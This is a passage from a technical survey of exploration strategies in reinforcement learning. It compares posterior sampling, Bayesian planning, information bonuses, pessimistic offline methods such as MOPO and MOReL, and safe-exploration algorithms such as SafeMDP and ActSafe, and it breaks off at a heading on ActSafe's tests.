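Posterior sampling is an approximation that requires much less computation. It is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) analysed a version for MDPs with episodes in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP from its posterior and works out the best policy for it. It follows that policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior. The agent explores because the draws differ, and it explores less as the posterior narrows.

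They prove that expected regret after T steps is at most of the order of

τ · S · √(A · T · log(SAT)),

where τ is the length of an episode. The proof rests on a neat observation. Given the data so far, the real MDP and the sampled MDP have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable value is the same in both on average. Expected regret therefore equals the average gap between what the policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in reality. The agent's own data shrink this gap, because they come from the states that the policy visits.

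In simulations by Osband and colleagues, posterior sampling clearly outperformed the optimistic algorithm UCRL2. They suggest that UCRL2 explores too much because it assumes its estimates are wrong in the most favourable direction for every state and action at once. A sampled MDP is rarely so extreme. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) later reduced the bound's dependence on the number of states from S to √S.

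These guarantees are averages over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that they don't rule out slow learning on particular MDPs, and that later variants add optimism to obtain bounds that hold for every MDP.

In the corridor, posterior sampling gives up the main advantage of the Bayesian view, because the decision to enter no longer depends on h. The agent enters whenever it draws the shortcut, which happens with probability 0.3. If it draws a pit or a dead end, it stays on the known route and learns nothing, so its next draw has the same probabilities. The chance that it has entered within ten draws is

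1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

When the agent enters, it falls into a pit with probability h. At h = 0.7, it faces the same 70 percent chance of a pit as the optimist, usually a few draws later. It would also never use the lamp, because nothing is uncertain within a single sampled environment and looking would only waste a step.

Posterior sampling can also lose a lot of reward where there are no traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example equivalent to a choice among 101 levers. The first lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever, so it loses 0.01 per step compared with the best lever, or 1 over 100 steps. Posterior sampling tries about 50 of the other levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. Osband and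 colleagues acknowledge that their method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, found a similar weakness in a 10-by-10 maze with one hidden source of reward. In 50 runs, posterior sampling never found the source within the first 50 steps and did much worse than an approximate Bayesian planner. The sampling agent would draw a location, walk there and wait until the next draw, although four steps without reward were enough to rule out that square with 99 percent confidence. The failure was partly due to the agent's planner, which often could not search far enough ahead to reach the location drawn.

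### When the agent stops exploring for good

A common objection to full Bayesian planning is that the agent can stop exploring while it is still wrong about its environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to "0 forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

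At step 0 the second action pays with probability 1/4. If it does, the agent can earn 1 forever. If it does not, the agent has lost one step and can return to the safe action. As a discounted average per step, trying it once is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores at first.

Now suppose that the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total prior probability of only 1/204, so the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if every other case paid the maximum from then on, another try would be worth at most

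(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the second action again. If that action starts to give reward at step 101, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on.

A failure at any step from 9 onwards ends exploration, not just one at step 100. Another try is worthwhile only if the probability that the action will ever produce a reward is at least 1/11, and after a failure at step t this probability is 1/(t + 3). With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 1/101, so a more patient agent tests for longer before it stops.

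Whether this is a fault depends on the standard. By the agent's own prior, the action has only about a 1 in 200 chance of becoming rewarding after step 100, and guarding against that case would mean repeatedly giving up reward in all the others. Cohen and colleagues call the decision to stop reasonable, given their proof that agents face danger if they must eventually act optimally in every computable environment. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a Bayes-optimal agent converges to optimal behaviour in MDPs where it can always return to every state, provided that it looks further and further ahead over time.

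### A prior that rules out everything new

A more serious objection concerns the prior. The main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, however poor, there is what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as it earns more than some small amount ε.

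Suppose a Bayesian agent's prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. The remaining weight goes to an ordinary mixture of environments. As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their weights, which are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95 percent sure that any departure would end all reward. It therefore expects at most 0.048 a step from departing, and keeps to the policy if it expects the policy to earn more than 0.05 a step.

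Aslanides demonstrated this in his maze. He gave the agent a prior under which the squares next to it were very probably traps, with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was 1 per step. The agent waited there for the whole run and collected no reward, although the maze contained no traps.

The corridor shows the same effect in a milder form. An agent that starts with h = 0.3 stays out, and staying out gives it no evidence about h, even if the corridor is a shortcut. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the lamp or a record of similar corridors, could help, but only if the prior lets that evidence change the agent's estimate of h, which a dogmatic prior by definition does not.

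Leike and Hutter reply that the priors in their proofs should count as unnatural, though they know of no accepted definition of a natural one. They also suggest adding exploration to the Bayesian plan. One agent that does this, BayesExp, temporarily ignores reward whenever it expects to learn enough, and acts to gain as much information as possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names posterior sampling as another remedy. Either remedy can free an agent from a bad prior, but it also removes the protection of a good one. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp must take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If an agent stays out of a corridor because of h, it cannot tell from data on the known route whether its caution is a bias or a correct judgement.

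### Paying the agent for information

Recent work on Bayesian exploration bonuses makes the search for information practical in larger problems. The bonus that Caron and colleagues recommend is the expected information gain, which an ensemble of models can estimate before the agent acts:

expected gain = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If two models both give a door a 50 percent chance of opening, each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average, so the expected gain from trying the door is zero. If one model is certain that the door will open and the other is certain that it will not, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit but each prediction has an entropy of zero, so the expected gain is 1 bit. The expected gain is therefore a measure of disagreement within the ensemble.

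Caron and colleagues tested it on a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the noise varied with speed and position, their planner solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. With a bonus for the total uncertainty of the prediction, including noise, it succeeded in 8. In a set of simulated mazes, planning and the bonus each brought little improvement alone, but the combination reached the goal in far fewer steps.

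They also prove that, for one kind of Gaussian process model, the bonus shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d/α)) after n observations, where d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α = 2, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten.

This kind of bonus rewards an agent for information itself, whereas a Bayes-adaptive agent values information only for the reward it leads to. In the corridor, the two approaches can lead to opposite choices. Entering reveals which of the three possibilities is true, so the expected information gain is the entropy of the probabilities 0.3, h and 0.7 − h. This is 1.30 bits at h = 0.1 and 1.57 bits at h = 0.3, so the bonus grows as the pit becomes more likely. At h = 0.3, where the Bayesian agent stays out, a bonus of 0.13 per bit is enough to make it enter.

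## The case for pessimism: stay where the model can be trusted

A pessimistic agent values an action by the worst, or nearly the worst, result consistent with its data. It therefore stays where it has plenty of data, unless even a bad outcome elsewhere would be an improvement. This is the opposite of the effect of an information bonus, which draws an agent towards the gaps in its model.

The main technical argument for pessimism is model exploitation, because the overestimates that attract a planner are usually largest where data are scarce.

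### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each truly worth 5. The model's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the plan with the highest estimate appears to be worth about 7.5 on average when it is really worth 5. The overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans. With 10,000 plans, the highest estimate averages about 8.9.

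A real model's errors also differ in size from place to place. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans stay where data are dense and have errors with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the other 10 cross a region with little data and keep the standard deviation of 1. All the plans are still worth 5, but the planner now picks one of the 10 poorly known plans more than 99 percent of the time. Even if those 10 were truly worth only 4, it would pick one of them about two times in three. A planner that maximises predicted value therefore tends to choose plans that cross regions with little data, even without an exploration bonus.

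An agent that keeps acting can correct these errors. Pessimistic methods developed fastest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out before its policy is final.

### Short simulations that start from real data

One remedy is to give errors less time to build up. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, first worked out how far a policy's real return can fall below the return its model predicts. If the policy is the one that collected the data, the shortfall is at most

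2γ · r_max · ε/(1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest reward and ε is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) enters squared because an error can happen at any step and can spoil every step after it. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1 percent, the permitted shortfall is 198 · r_max. If rewards cannot be negative, the largest possible return is 100 · r_max, so the bound guarantees nothing.

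The MBPO algorithm replaces a few long simulations with many short ones. It picks a state at random from the agent's real experience, simulates k steps from there with the current policy, and adds the result to the training data, so errors can grow for at most k steps. Sutton's Dyna is the special case k = 1.

The choice of k involves a compromise. Let ε_π measure how far the policy has changed since the agent collected its data, and let ε_m be the model's error under the new policy. The bound that Janner and colleagues derive for the shortfall simplifies to

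2 · r_max · [ γᵏ · ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k · ε_m/(1 − γ) ].

Longer simulations shrink the first term, because more of the training data reflects the new policy, but they increase the second. With γ = 0.99, the best length is zero unless the model's error is smaller than the change in policy. The best length is 11 steps if the error is nine tenths of that change, and about 70 if it is half. Under a cruder version of the bound, in which model error grows as fast as the policy changes, it is always best not to use the model. Janner and colleagues could justify simulation only after measuring how well their models predicted the results of nearby policies.

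On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that a leading model-free method reached in 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, it did best when the simulation length k rose gradually from 1 to 15 steps, though single-step simulations kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. The model's predicted returns on the hopper closely followed the real ones, and its predictions across all the tasks tended to be too low, so the policies were not exploiting the model's errors.

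MBPO limits the length of a simulation but not which states it visits. Three steps into a region without data can produce more model error than a hundred steps through states the data covers well.

### Penalties and forbidden regions

Two programs from 2020 dealt with location directly, and both were meant for offline learning. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced, keeps the short simulations but changes the reward to

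r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u is an upper bound on the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The right λ depends on how much a model error can change the value estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of any state lies between 0 and 10. A model that assigns 5 percent of the probability to the wrong next states can overestimate the value of the next state by at most 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting. With λ = 9, the penalty is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, which cancels the largest possible overestimate. If the agent subtracts such a penalty at every step, the penalised return in the model cannot exceed the real return, so the agent is maximising a lower bound on the real return.

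Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least

(real return of π) − 2λ · (total discounted error bound along π's simulated path)

for every policy π. It therefore does nearly as well as any policy that keeps to places where the model is accurate, which normally includes the policy that collected the data.

The proof requires a true upper bound on the error, and nobody has one for a neural network. In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts, and a person chooses λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The choice is also odd because Chua and colleagues had warned that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values away from the training data. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type now typically use ensemble disagreement instead.

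The penalty still lets the agent go beyond what it has already seen. In one test, the recorded data showed a half-cheetah running, and the new task rewarded it for jumping as well. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on the new task, compared with 2,971 for MBPO, which has no penalty, and 4,017 for MOPO. In another test, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle using data of it running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO only 14, so in this case nearly all of the result depended on the penalty.

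MOReL, by Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), forbids the uncertain actions that MOPO only discourages. It marks a state-action pair as unknown if the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a threshold. In the planning model, every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

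R-MAX uses the same construction with the opposite reward, since its imaginary state gives the maximum reward forever. Kidambi and colleagues point out that R-MAX and E3 had already divided the environment into known and unknown parts, though not to be pessimistic. Two agents with the same data and the same division can thus behave in opposite ways solely because they assign different values to the unknown part.

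MOReL compared its method with a planner that used the same kind of model without the HALT state. That planner did fairly well at first, but on three of four walking and running tasks its real performance could quickly collapse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, and the predicted return never went far above the real one.

Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty has an advantage over a hard limit, because the agent can take a few risky steps and come back. The scores only partly support this. On 12 standard datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, but MOPO did better on all four half-cheetah datasets. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that HALT does not appear in MOReL's published code, and that the penalty in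 the code differs significantly from the one in the MOReL paper, so these scores are weaker evidence about the HALT state than they seem.

Neither method can make up for missing coverage. When Kidambi and colleagues gave MOReL data from a random policy instead of a partly trained one, its score on the four-legged robot fell from 3,663 to 1,001. They also prove that this limit applies to every offline learner. Suppose the best policy spends a small fraction ε of its discounted time on state-action pairs that are missing from the data. In some environments, any policy learned from those data then loses at least

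r_max · ε/(4(1 − γ)² · log(1/(1 − γ))).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.002, the loss is about 1.1 · r_max. The missing pairs account for only 0.2 of a step out of the roughly 100 that count, so the loss is more than five times the reward they could yield by themselves. It is this large because a short stretch without data can cut the agent off from everything beyond it.

Later work has kept both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a robotic world model and trains policies offline for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulation when it leaves the covered region and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state that gives zero reward. Zero reward is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise expect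 a positive return. If every step elsewhere gives a reward of −1, HALT is the best state to reach, which is why MOReL uses a negative reward.

### Ending a simulation when too much information is lost

With a reliable measure of uncertainty, a program can set the length of each simulation separately. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modified MBPO to let simulations run longer where the model's uncertainty is low. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) presented the successor to this method, Infoprop, in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

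Infoprop addresses a flaw in the usual way of simulating with an ensemble, which is to pick one network at random at each step and sample from its prediction. The simulated path then varies because of both the randomness of the environment and the disagreement between the networks. The disagreement accumulates, and after a number of steps the simulated states are far more spread out than real ones would be.

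Infoprop separates the two sources. It merges the networks' predictions into a single estimate, giving more weight to the networks that predict less noise. For a state with one dimension, let s² be the noise variance in the merged estimate and d² the variance of the networks' means around it. The program then computes

K = s²/(s² + d²),

which is the aleatoric share of the total variance. When it draws a sample, it moves only the fraction K of the way from the merged mean to the sample. The variance that remains, (1 − K) · s², reflects how unsure the program is about what the real environment would have done. If the networks agree exactly, K is 1 and nothing remains. With s² = 0.04 and d² = 0.01, K is 0.8 and the remaining variance is 0.008.

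Infoprop converts this remaining uncertainty into bits of lost information. It ends a simulation if a single step loses too much, which happens when the path leaves the region covered by the data. It also ends one if the total loss becomes too large, because small errors can add up. For example, with a total limit of 1 bit, a path that loses 0.01 bits per step can run for 100 steps, and one that loses 0.1 bits per step can run for 10.

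A version of Infoprop that trains its policy on these simulations achieved the best results of its time among Dyna-style methods on common simulated robot tasks, using much longer simulations than earlier programs could. Stopping a simulation keeps false data out of training, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid the region where the simulation stopped when it acts in reality.

### What the worst case costs in the corridor

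In the corridor example, a fully pessimistic agent values entering at 0, because the corridor may be a pit. The known route is worth 5, so the agent never enters for any h above zero. At h = 0.1, entering is worth 5.7 on average, so the agent forgoes 0.7. It does better than an agent that enters by 0.2 at h = 0.3 and by 2 at h = 0.7. In the long row of corridors, it gives up about 1.5 in average value but never ends up in a pit, while the optimist and the Bayesian agent each have a 25 percent chance of doing so at h = 0.1.

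The rule is harder to defend in two other cases. If a pit is impossible, the worst case is a dead end, worth 4.5. That is still less than 5, so the agent stays out and forgoes 1.15 even though there is no danger. The agent also won't use the lamp to look inside first. On average the lamp is worth 5.85, but in the worst case looking takes one step and reveals nothing useful, which again gives 4.5. An agent that considers only the worst outcome therefore assigns no value to information.

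MOPO's penalty can be stricter or milder than this. At h = 0.1, a model that averages over the possibilities gives a pit a probability of 0.1, so if the corridor is a pit, the model has misplaced 90 percent of the probability. With the theoretical λ of 9, the penalty is 8.1 and entering is worth 5.7 − 8.1 = −2.4, which is less than the value of the pit itself. With any λ below about 0.78, the agent enters. People set λ by hand, so their choice largely determines whether the agent enters.

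The most serious objection to pessimism is that the agent never learns what lies beyond its data. Like a Bayesian agent that stays out of the corridor, it gathers no evidence that could change its beliefs. This objection doesn't apply to offline learners, because someone else has already chosen their data. But if an agent collects its own data, its first dataset could permanently limit what it can achieve.

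### Letting the certain region grow

Dyna-SAuR, from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), offers a reply. It trains one policy to earn reward and another to act as a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest action it considers safe. The filter treats entering an uncertain region as a failure, just like a fall. The program repeats the following cycle:

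1. It fits an ensemble of seven networks to all the data so far, and uses Infoprop's measure to mark the region where the model is certain.
2. It trains the filter entirely in simulation, so the filter's own mistakes do no harm.
3. It trains the reward-seeking policy with the filter switched on, both in simulation and in the real environment.
4. It adds the new real data to the record and starts again.

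The filter learns from a simple reward. It receives 1 for every simulated step that is both safe and certain. When a step is not, it receives −1/(1 − γ) and the simulation ends. If this happens after T steps, the filter's return is

(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, that is −100 for an immediate failure, about 0 for one after 69 steps, and about 90 for one after 300. A small penalty for restrictiveness keeps the filter from blocking more than necessary.

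The filter divides the possible actions into those it allows and those it forbids. If the action is a single force on a cart, between −1 and 1, the filter might allow only forces of at least 0.2. It would then change a proposed force of −0.5 to 0.2. For a robot with six motors, the boundary between the two sets is a flat surface in a six-dimensional space of actions.

The filter keeps the agent inside the region where the model counts as certain, but that region can grow because some uncertainty remains within it. Data from near the edge make the model more accurate just beyond it. As a rough illustration, take the Gaussian process from the first section and suppose the agent may go wherever the remaining variance is at most 0.64. One observation then lets the agent go anywhere within a distance ℓ of it, and another at the edge extends that range by nearly ℓ. Covering a line of length 10ℓ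 takes about ten observations, but filling a region 10ℓ wide takes on the order of 10⁴ in four dimensions and 10¹⁷ in seventeen. A task uses only a small part of such a region, though the agent still has to find that part.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a task with four state dimensions and one with seventeen. In the first, CartPole, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track. The initial data came from far from the goal, so the region where the model's predictions were certain had to expand a long way. In the second, a simulated two-legged walker had to move forward while keeping its height and lean within limits. This requires foresight, because once the walker has jumped too high, no action in the air can keep it within the height limit.

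They ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than every other method, including PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the expected number of failures with a safety budget. On CartPole it had at most one failure per run. These counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints.

Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the safe methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna, which uses the same kind of model without a filter, earned more on both tasks but failed far more often. The filter accounts for some of the difference in reward. On the walker, Dyna-SAuR's performance was good but stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that it does not yet expand its certain region efficiently in high-dimensional spaces.

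They also measured how conservative the certain region is by comparing predictions from the first five models of a CartPole run with real outcomes on two grids of states. Every state-action pair inside the certain region had a one-step error below 0.01, but the model was just as accurate in a considerably larger area. The filter therefore kept the agent out of places that the model already predicted well. This is encouraging for safety on a small problem, but it does not show whether ensemble disagreement can be trusted in general.

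### Checking a plan before every action

Dyna-SAuR's filter is a trained network, so it offers no strict guarantee, as Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge. A predictive safety filter instead makes a new plan at every step. Before the agent acts, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps every predicted state within the safety limits, and ends in a set of states where the system can remain safe indefinitely. The filter lets the proposed action through if it can begin such a sequence, and otherwise changes it as little as possible to meet these conditions.

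Most of these filters rely on engineering models or Gaussian processes. Earlier attempts to use ensembles of neural networks did not account for model exploitation, so a filter could approve a plan because the model was wrong about it. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) address this in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* with UPSi, a filter that requires the whole plan to stay where the model is certain. UPSi measures certainty by averaging the share K from Infoprop over the dimensions of the state.

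UPSi predicts a region for each future step instead of a single state. The region grows as noise accumulates, and the filter adds a margin for the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear over short distances. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these regions contain every state the real system can reach, provided that the model is unbiased and does not underestimate the noise wherever it is considered certain. In a test on CartPole, all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the predicted regions.

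The version of UPSi tested during learning uses several shortcuts that break the formal guarantee. It still caused fewer violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter on a pendulum, on CartPole and on a simulated drone with twelve state dimensions, over eight runs each. The improvement was larger on CartPole and the drone than on the pendulum, as one would expect if exploitation gets worse with more dimensions. Unlike Dyna-SAuR, UPSi earned about as much reward as the same learner without a filter. However, solving the planning problem is slow, and UPSi has not yet run on a physical robot.

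A related method, MUARL, estimates both kinds of uncertainty with one network instead of an ensemble. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes MUARL's planner, which penalises predicted harm and model uncertainty together and adjusts the two penalties automatically, so nobody has to choose λ by hand. In simulated navigation tasks, MUARL broke the safety limits less than the methods it was compared with and remained competitive on reward.

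Filters like Dyna-SAuR address the objection only where experience in one state helps the agent predict what will happen in nearby ones. An agent that has moved a cart to position 2, for example, can predict fairly well what will happen at 2.1. But no amount of experience on the known route shows whether the corridor contains a shortcut or a pit. The networks' predictions for the first step inside would continue to disagree, so the filter would block that step however much data the agent had gathered outside.

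## The case for exploring only within limits shown to be safe

An agent can be pessimistic about harm and optimistic about what it might learn. Safe exploration methods estimate a policy's potential harm using the worst model that still fits the data, and they allow only policies whose harm stays within a limit under that model. Among those policies, the agent picks one that could yield new information or a high reward.

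An agent that follows this combined rule may shine a lamp into the corridor, because looking does no harm and may reveal something useful. A fully pessimistic agent never does this. When the new data rule out some models, the worst case improves and more policies come within the limit. Dyna-SAuR's certain region also grows with new data, but its agent does not deliberately seek that data.

### Exploring only where a return is likely

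An early version of the rule allowed the agent to explore only where it could get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that almost all proposed exploration methods assumed ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot helicopter cannot take off again after a crash, so those methods' guarantees do not cover it.

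One safety rule assumes that someone will recall the agent at a random moment. A policy meets a safety level of 0.98 if the agent could then return to its starting state with a probability of at least 0.98, averaged over all the environments it considers possible. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.999 the agent has about a thousand steps on average before it must turn back.

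The agent needs a single return plan that works across these possible environments. Suppose it drops into a room with two doors and cannot tell which one leads home and which one locks behind it. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50 percent chance of taking it.

Planning with the average of the possible models also gives the wrong answer. Suppose the agent steps down a ledge, and there is a 0.8 probability that it can climb back up. In the average model, every attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get back eventually. In reality, the ledge is either low enough to climb or too high, and trying again doesn't change which, so the true probability of return is 0.8.

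Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets their condition is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore use a stricter condition that a program can check. It keeps the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of the outcome. For a move that always works with probability q and otherwise never works, the penalty is

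2q(1 − q) per attempt.

At the ledge, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. The average model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the calculated probability of return is 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the estimate is cautious. The program first finds the best policy for returning from each state, then looks for the policy with the largest exploration bonus among those that meet the safety condition. Any explorer that uses bonuses, including R-MAX, can work under this limit.

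Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a 2-by-1-kilometre terrain model of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it could never leave. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty (entropy) about the height map in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
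|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a limit promptly got stuck in a crater, and even the rover with the strictest limit learned more than twice as much. Caution can therefore speed up exploration where traps are common. A limit of 0.98 calculated from the average model, without the penalty, did as badly as no limit. The figure for 0.70 is harder to interpret, because one result on one piece of terrain does not show how often such a loose limit would leave the rover in a crater.

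The rover also replans after every step, treating its current position as the new home, so the safety level applies to each plan and not to the whole journey. If an agent took the full 2 percent risk allowed in each of 100 independent decisions, it would have a 13 percent chance of getting through all of them safely.

### Judging a state by its neighbours

To know that a state is safe before visiting it, an agent must infer something about it from other states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm built on this inference. It assumes that the agent knows where each move leads but not how safe each state is. Each state has a safety score. The agent must stay in states that score above a threshold, and it can measure a state's score only by visiting it.

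The scores of two states can differ by at most L times the distance between them. A Gaussian process fitted to the measurements gives a lower and an upper bound for each score. The agent can then classify a state as safe without visiting it if some state in its safe set satisfies

lower bound − L × distance ≥ threshold.

If the lower bound is 2 above the threshold and L is 0.5 per metre, everything within 4 metres is safe. SafeMDP repeats the following steps:

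1. It updates the bounds with the latest measurement and classifies states with the rule above.
2. From the states classified as safe, it keeps those that the agent can reach from its current safe set and from which it can return through safe states.
3. It looks for expanders, which are states in this set where a measurement as high as the upper bound would show that at least one more state is safe.
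4. It sends the agent along the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, and takes a measurement there.

The algorithm stops when no expander has a gap wider than a chosen accuracy ε. It uses the lower bounds to decide where the agent may go and the upper bounds to decide where a measurement might expand the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, it needs only finitely many measurements to find all the states that any learner could show to be safe from the same starting set, up to the accuracy ε.

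SafeMDP was tested on a smaller piece of the same area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into states one metre wide. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold was set at 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

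Versions of the method that lacked one of its parts did much worse. When it wasn't required to keep a way back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders and measured wherever it was most uncertain stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move.

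In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed the bounds at a much smaller width than in the proof, aiming for safety in each round instead of over the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to make exploration both safe and effective, so the result depends on someone knowing approximately how rough the terrain is.

### ActSafe: enlarging a set of safe policies

A robot that is still learning how it moves does not know where its actions lead, so it cannot use SafeMDP. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns the dynamics and applies the same reasoning to whole policies. It limits the expected total cost of each T-step episode to a safety budget d.

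After each episode, ActSafe fits a model with error bounds of β · σ, as H-UCRL does. A model of the dynamics counts as plausible if its predictions lie within the bounds from every episode so far, for every state and action, so the set of plausible models never grows. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. If the set contains the true dynamics, the policy's real expected cost can't exceed its pessimistic cost.

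ActSafe starts with a few policies that someone has already shown to be safe. It adds a new policy π to this safe set if the set contains a policy π′ for which

pessimistic cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D is a bound on how much the expected costs of the two policies can differ. If every action differs by an amount Δ, and Δ is small, then

D = T · Δ · (L_c + T · C_max · L_f/σ_w),

where C_max is the largest cost per step, σ_w the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics, and L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the next state can change with the action. The L_c term covers the different costs of the actions themselves. The other term covers their consequences, because a different action may lead to a different state and so affect the cost of every later step.

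This rule may permit only tiny steps. With T = 10, C_max = L_c = L_f = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, changing every action by only 0.001 gives D = 1.01, although no episode can cost more than 10. If the budget is 3 and the pessimistic cost of the current policy is 2, the agent can barely change its behaviour. Once data bring the pessimistic cost down to 1, it can change its actions by twice as much. To enlarge the safe set, the agent therefore has to reduce its uncertainty about policies already in the set.

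An agent that only pursues reward might never collect the data that would show a better policy to be safe. Those data may lie along a route with little reward, and even an optimistic agent has no reason to take that route if the reward there is known to be low. ActSafe therefore begins by ignoring reward. In each episode of this first phase, it selects the safe policy and the plausible model that together give the highest total uncertainty along the predicted path. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the safe set.

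The theorem about ActSafe has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the early ones. And after enough episodes, the agent can find a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the set that it could reach in H enlargements if it knew costs to an accuracy of ε. The required number of episodes n satisfies

n/(Γ_n · β_n⁴) ≥ constant · (H + 1) · T⁶/ε²,

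where Γ_n, the maximum information gain, measures how much the agent can still learn from n episodes. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by at least 64, so the theorem shows that learning will finish but gives no practical estimate of when.

The guarantee also covers only policies that the agent can reach by a series of safe changes. A robot may be safe at a slow walk and at a fast run but fall over at every speed in between. If it starts with the walk, a method like ActSafe will never find the run.

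### Tests of ActSafe

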